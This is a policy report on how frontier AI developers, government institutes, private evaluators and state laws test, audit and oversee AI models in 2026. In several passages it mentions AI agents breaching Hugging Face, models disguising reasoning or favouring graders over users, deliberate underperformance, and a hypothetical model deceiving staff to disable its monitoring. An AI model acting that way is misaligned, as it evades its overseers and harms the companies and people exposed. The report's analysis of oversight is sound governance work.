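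Some rewriting of the rules is healthy, because companies set their first thresholds before anyone had seen a model near them, and a firm that can't correct a bad test will keep using it. Pauses still happened after Anthropic's pledge ended. OpenAI stopped some training in the summer and again in September, and Anthropic delayed pre-training new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. But these pauses were voluntary, and an outsider could not have predicted them from the published rules.

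### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed moving the decision earlier by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

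The guidelines cover how to train, contain and monitor a model during reinforcement learning only, not internal or external deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should set limits on test awareness that block a training run if exceeded, hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders so the model doesn't learn to disguise its thoughts, and keep agents' records where nobody can alter them.

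IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the proposal would also let several senior managers, such as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each veto a run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Staff would record dissenting views. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff, so that one layer of management does not hold them all. He doubts that completing every item on the list would make a sufficient case for a far more capable system.

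OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, a looser arrangement than in the 2025 framework, where the group recommends safeguards to the leadership.

OpenAI's leaders later proposed common standards for the industry, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. At the first limit, the test would be whether people can still monitor what the model does. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities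 the model gave to the N pieces of text that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N]

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower number is better. The measure takes little compute and needs no simulated attack. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time to help establish a common standard, but the figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

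## Who tests besides the developer

OpenAI's perplexity figures are one of many safety claims that only the developer can check. Independent assessors are organizations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. They include government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial firms, and they mostly work at the developer's invitation.

### Tests, audits and certificates

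A test of a model measures what it can do, how well its safeguards work, or how it behaves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term "third party assessments" for such tests when they confirm a developer's safety claims or add evidence for them.

An auditor checks whether the developer did what its safety framework or the law requires, for example whether it ran the tests it promised and whether the right people approved the release. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

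Certification adds an authority that decides whether a product meets a standard and can keep it off the market if it doesn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something close to this in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wants qualified third parties to test every frontier model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical inspections before they enter service.

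Some outside work falls between these categories. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year, judging the company's reasoning about risk as well as its test scores.

### What outsiders get to see

Anyone can attack a released product, as Cisco did with its multi-message conversations. The tester doesn't need the developer's permission but has to work with the safeguards in place, and the public is already exposed to any danger the tester finds.

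Early access lets outside organizations test a model before its release. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave early checkpoints and the final candidates of its o3 model to the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular.

Some testers also get a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Testing this version shows what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

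Even full access to a model doesn't give outside evaluators everything they need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Evaluators can't learn by prompting a model whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or what staff do when an alarm goes off. They need internal documents and conversations with employees. Apollo wants to do this kind of embedded work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach support it.

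The time outside testers get matters as much as their access. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, two people from METR and one from another non-profit, at first got two days at OpenAI's offices. Two further invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

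Testers who have their software ready may be able to finish automated hacking tests in a few days, because they can run many copies at once. Reading the transcripts takes longer, and a trial with human novices is impossible in a few days.

### The American government's testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, is part of NIST, in the US Commerce Department. It was already working with OpenAI when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after release. CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

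Classified testing lets the government use secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that a private tester would not have, but the public cannot check the results. The agreements are voluntary, as are the product improvements that CAISI hopes will follow.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026; Independent en Español, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets.

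The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. They may be right, but while the reports remain unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has interfered with them.

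The centre still issues guidance. In October, it published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists independent external auditors among the recommendations.

A second federal scheme involves the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a classified assessment of how well AI models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", a term the order doesn't publicly define. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive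 them.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would seem to be doing what the order asks. The period starts at the first limited release, which is earlier than in many other testing arrangements. But the scheme is voluntary and covers only hacking, so a model that was very good at biology but useless for cyberattacks could go unexamined under it.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed this the day before a meeting with the companies but gave no details of the contents. Stanciuc's (2026) *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* noted that the framework came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework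 was still secret on 10 September.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both writes the standard and judges which models meet it, and that nobody can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. However, an extra step would be hard to fit into a window of at most 30 days.

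### Britain's institute and the private evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so its tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra depended on the developers' cooperation. It doesn't need that cooperation to test a model with published weights, which anyone can download.

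An institute that relies on voluntary access has to keep the goodwill of companies whose products it may criticise. AISI still published its finding about Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, which OpenAI can't have welcomed. But OpenAI had already described that work in its system card, with a lower figure than the one in AISI's later report. An institute that depends on voluntary access may also have little control over who reports its findings first.

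Among private evaluators, METR is best known for measuring time horizons and Apollo Research for testing for deception. Apollo has worked with OpenAI for some time. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint studies which found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. Apollo also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so a developer whose models it tests could also be its customer.

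Irregular, by contrast, builds test environments for Anthropic. Such a contractor brings outside expertise, but it can hardly provide an independent check on tests it helped set up.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers bring outside evaluators into their offices and give them "employee-like access" to verify whether the companies kept to their safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

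Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) argues that a company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators who see that material can publish their conclusions and part of the evidence. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

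Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can't block METR's publications but may remove material in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

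The first big publication after this announcement was less open than these terms suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the categories it had listed in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster.

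METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say how much they depended on material Anthropic had removed. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This is far better than removing material without saying so. But METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. A second expert would especially want to read evidence like this, but readers have only METR's interpretation of it.

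OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors would get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the agreements in detail, and Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares all four.

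| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI decides in advance which staff it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Can't publish results on models that stay inside the company |
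| Goodfire | What happens inside a model's network during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, the longest stay among outside testers with a published schedule. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means, but Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

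Transluce has six weeks of access to OpenAI, starting in early December. OpenAI had to approve each person Transluce sent, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will have at least one such model to examine, but its public report must leave out the findings. A public report under these terms couldn't have discussed the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

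Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he thinks the arrangement clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She adds that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks unscripted conversations matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed.

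OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Some caution is reasonable in a first trial, especially one involving trade secrets and unreleased models. But Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier, so it is hard for OpenAI to argue that more access was impractical.

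### A standards body and California's register of auditors

Each of these agreements has its own terms, so results are hard to compare across companies. In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in a July essay, using as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Elon Musk proposed that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals have the necessary skill, but they also have reasons to find fault and to seek one another's secrets.

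Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, warns that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants common measurement standards, a way to alert others when a model fails a check, and a duty to fix what the testers find. A standards body could set the standards quite easily, but the duty to fix problems would need a contract with penalties or a law.

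On 9 September, California Governor Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which a law firm's summary on Mondaq describes as the first American rules on who may conduct AI audits. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in the state to register with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a capability test alone does not seem to count.

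Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the auditor's findings, the limits of the audit, whether the company followed its own safety standards and how it should correct any deficiencies. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors. An auditor that demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can become an independent verification organisation, which must report every year on its methods, governance and funding. The agency must let companies reuse similar audits they have already paid for, after a check for gaps.

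Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although Illinois has made audits mandatory. California offers legal protection as an incentive. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers don't yet know how much weight a court would give it. If courts give audits too much weight, companies could use cheap, lenient ones to protect themselves from liability, but if courts give them none, companies have little reason to pay for thorough ones.

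Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's summary gives two dates for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also asked for expert advice by 16 November on stronger measures, including stationing verification organisations inside frontier developers and having them check safety frameworks and transparency reports.

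### Money, staff and capacity

AB 1405 bars an auditor from working where any financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Auditors also can't review their own earlier work, so a firm couldn't audit controls it had built. Anthropic has a similar standard for its evaluators, who shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

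Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs and the use of equipment and office space, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it expects a broader assessment in early 2027 and the two haven't settled the conditions. Any assessor that needs a developer's invitation has the same incentive, whether or not it is paid.

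Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its role closely resembles contract work, and he cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is some evidence of its independence, but OpenAI's recent interest in buying it still sets it apart from an ordinary outside tester.

Staff who move between developers and auditors bring both useful knowledge and old loyalties. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. A manager who ran a developer's cyber tests until January 2028 could not audit them until January 2029. As Mondaq summarizes it, the rule covers only people who move from the developer to the auditor. An auditor who hopes for a job at the developer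 may have as strong a reason to be lenient.

Stricter rules also reduce the already small number of people available to do outside testing. METR now has work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI had already listed METR and Apollo as testers for o3 in 2025. Demand is about to grow. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that companies that signed the White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Large consultancies may fill part of the gap. Anthropic already works with Accenture, which has plenty of staff but less of a record in testing frontier models.

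"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared the team to the inspectors regulators station in large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of experience. Bank inspectors also work for an authority that can compel the bank to act, while METR can only publish its findings.

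A rough calculation supports part of Krell's objection. Suppose six people each read 50 randomly chosen records of AI agents' work a day for 20 days, or 6,000 in total. If serious misbehaviour occurs in one record in 1,600, about the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra in replayed tasks, they have about a 2% chance of seeing no cases, since (1 − 1/1,600)^6,000 ≈ 0.02. If it occurs in one record in 100,000, that chance rises to 94%. A small team can therefore find common problems but will probably miss rare ones unless it knows where to look. AI agents could read far more records, but the Hugging Face investigation showed how unreliable their summaries can be.

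### How far the comparison with accounting goes

People who want mandatory AI audits often point to financial audits, where the company also pays its own auditor. That system works tolerably well because the law imposes other controls. The United States tightened those controls after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a public board to inspect audit firms and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also restricts moves from audit firms to the companies they audit, which AB 1405's 12-month rule leaves open. An audit firm generally can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year.

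Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, also argues from the accounting profession's experience that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The lesson applies well to AI. For example, OpenAI's account of the weeks before the Hugging Face breach is a reconstruction, and an auditor would want logs that nobody could have edited afterwards.

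The comparison with financial auditing is weaker on what the auditor checks. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding, for example, when a sale counts as revenue, and they can compare a company's books with bank statements and customers' records. An AI auditor has to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, in OpenAI's words, and nearly all the evidence comes from the developer's own systems. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants in good standing automatically meet some of the independence and reporting requirements. That is sensible for checking whether a company followed its procedures, but accountancy training doesn't cover how to recognise a model that is deliberately underperforming.

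Financial accounts also cover a fixed period, usually a year, so the events under review don't change while the auditor works. By contrast, OpenAI went through three versions of Astra between September and December 2026, one of which it never released. An auditor who started with the first would have reported on a model the company had already replaced.

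## Disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states now have disclosure rules for frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some of the Illinois duties start only in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

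Legislators writing a disclosure duty must decide who discloses what, to whom and by when, how much a company may redact, and what the penalty is for failing to disclose or making a false statement. A weakness in one part can undermine the others. For example, a strict deadline achieves little if almost no event is reportable, and a company can defeat the purpose of a long list of required topics by redacting the important details.

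### Who must disclose

All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations and place most duties on "large" developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and uses another 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, although pre-training alone would have left it 30% below the 10^26 threshold. In California and New York, the company counts as a frontier developer from the start of training if it "intends to use" that much compute. If it decided on the extra training later, it crosses the threshold about three-quarters of the way through it. Illinois's definition doesn't mention intention, so the starting point is less clear.

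A company that earned $600 million in 2026 is a large developer throughout 2027, whatever it earns that year. A company that earned $450 million would still have to publish a basic transparency report, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules, so the smaller company would not be fined under the acts.

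New York's act covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the New York State Legislature's text. It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

### What counts as catastrophic

The three acts define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. California's act, as reproduced by Emerging Technology Observatory, defines it as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to "a single incident" that kills or seriously injures "more than 50 people" or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

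The model must also have done one of three things in that incident: given "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user".

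Risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form don't count, nor do risks from lawful federal activity. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage. The single-incident rule also leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as a million small frauds.

A "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report, and the acts list four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
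- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

These laws are meant to give governments early warning, but the first three categories cover only harm that has already happened. If thieves copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would have no incident to report until somebody was hurt. Only the deception category covers a near miss, and OpenAI could argue that even its agents' break-in at Hugging Face fell outside it.

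### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework, which the acts call a "frontier AI framework". It has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, protections, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and incident response. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives the state a better basis for objecting to a vague document. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

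Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic information such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier to check.

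Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers initially decide what is secret, and a trade secret can be the most informative part of a document, as METR found when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence.

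Frontier developers must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about their compliance with their own frameworks. The only exception is for statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so a sincere but careless claim could still break the law. The wording isn't limited to official filings, which suggests that it could also cover blog posts and interviews.

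### Where the three laws differ

The table compares the statutes, with the Illinois column taken from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
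| Normal incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or grounds for reasonable belief | 72 hours after grounds for reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts |
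| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

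### An incident on 1 March 2027

Suppose the $600 million developer discovers on the morning of 1 March 2027 that its model deceived staff to switch off its monitoring during ordinary internal work. The company judges that this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so the event fits the deception category. It must report the incident to New York and Illinois by the same time on 4 March, and to California by 16 March. If the company finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, by the morning of 2 March.

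The event that starts a reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can begin once the developer has learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California counts from "discovering" the incident. If alarms pointed to deception on 1 March but the company finished its investigation on 20 March, New York would probably expect the report by 4 March, while the company could argue that California's deadline was 4 April.

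None of the acts specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. A company could claim that it didn't know if its staff saw warning signs that its leaders didn't understand, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. New York's and Illinois's wording makes this claim harder to make than California's does.

The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers may amend it later. California and New York may accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule. Illinois will accept a federal scheme only if it also requires comparable independent audits.

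The public won't see the individual reports, because all three states exempt them from their open-records laws. Instead, the authorities will publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are few frontier developers and the definition of an incident is narrow, the early summaries could be nearly empty, and readers may not be able to tell whether there were few dangers or whether few were reported.

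### Reports on internal use

The regular summaries of internal-use risk give a state some information before any transparency report is due. Each law restricts this information to officials who are authorised or need to know it.

The duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a summary can be no better than the assessment it summarizes. The framework rules should stop a large developer from avoiding the subject, since it must describe how it assesses these risks and then follow that description. But the acts don't set a minimum depth for the assessments. California also lets the developer choose a reasonable schedule other than every three months, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to a different schedule.

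### Employees who report a danger

California and Illinois protect employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the state's act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

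In California, an employee who sues for retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Illinois's act doesn't contain these provisions, though the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies.

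SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a suppressed test result while working on the model's speed might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Contractors lost their protection during negotiations over the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). This is a significant loss because outside contractors help build and run some of the most dangerous tests.

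New York's act has no whistleblower section. Staff there have to rely on other laws.

### Registration in New York, audits in Illinois

New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and The Paypers (2026), a trade publication, reports that large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027. Each registration lists the company's names, offices, contact people and main owners. The act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without registering. The fine is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with $600 million in revenue. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work.

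Registration in New York matters mainly because of the new office that comes with it, DIGIT. Developers pay the office's running costs, and it can add reporting requirements by regulation, such as more information after an incident. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review developers' safety frameworks. New York can tighten some of its rules without a new law, while California's legislature has to pass one to change most of its rules.

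Illinois also requires annual registration, but its larger innovation is the independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require one of frontier developers. Large companies must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first become large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, though the company may pay the auditor if the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

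The auditor checks the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries, not the model itself. It may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the company can require it to read them on the premises without taking notes. In its report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess how much power the people responsible for safety have. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

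The act doesn't set a deadline for finishing an audit. A developer that hires its first auditor in 2028 might have nothing to publish until 2029, and by then the audit could describe models that customers have stopped using.

### No law requires a passing score

None of the three acts sets a test score that a model must reach before release. The California Assembly committee says SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but does not prescribe particular standards. A large developer chooses its own thresholds and protections, publishes them, follows them and summarises the results.

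Suppose the $600 million company finds that its new model gives novices substantial help in making a known pathogen. In California it must summarise this result in its transparency report, and can then release the model if its framework allows. If the company committed in its framework to release such models only with a particular filter, releasing the model without it is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If it committed only to "appropriate" protections, the Attorney General would first have to prove that the protections fell short of the company's own vague standard.

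SB 53 also lets a company change its promises, as long as it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days and follows it. In February 2026, weeks after the act took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and the act doesn't prohibit such changes. A law like this discourages companies from quietly breaking their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to violate.

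New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, barred developers from deploying a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that critical harm meant 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, and that developers would judge the risk themselves. The bill also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to show the Attorney General an unredacted safety protocol on request.

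New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, dates the amendment to 27 March 2026, nine months before any of the duties begin. The amended act contains none of those provisions. Even the original ban on release would have depended on the developer's own assessment, but a developer that released a model against its own evidence would have been accountable for that decision.

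### Compute and revenue as tests of coverage

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the two thresholds keep the law's scope clear, though the definition of a frontier model could be better.

Brookings reports the opposite worry, that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A company might stop training just short of 10^26 operations, or arrange its business to keep revenue below $500 million. The drafters anticipated some of this. They count affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid the rules by moving sales to a sister company, and they count later training, so it can't avoid them by training in stages. It would also be odd for a company to turn away millions in sales to avoid publishing documents that most of its competitors already write, though staying slightly under the compute threshold would cost it less.

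Companies that aren't trying to evade the law may be a bigger problem. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product yet has little revenue, so it doesn't count as "large" even if it trains one of the most capable models. It would not have to provide a framework or internal-use summaries, even though all its activity is internal at that stage.

Another gap arises when more than one company trains a model. If one company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. But California defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", and neither company reached the threshold by itself. On that reading, the finished model is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer.

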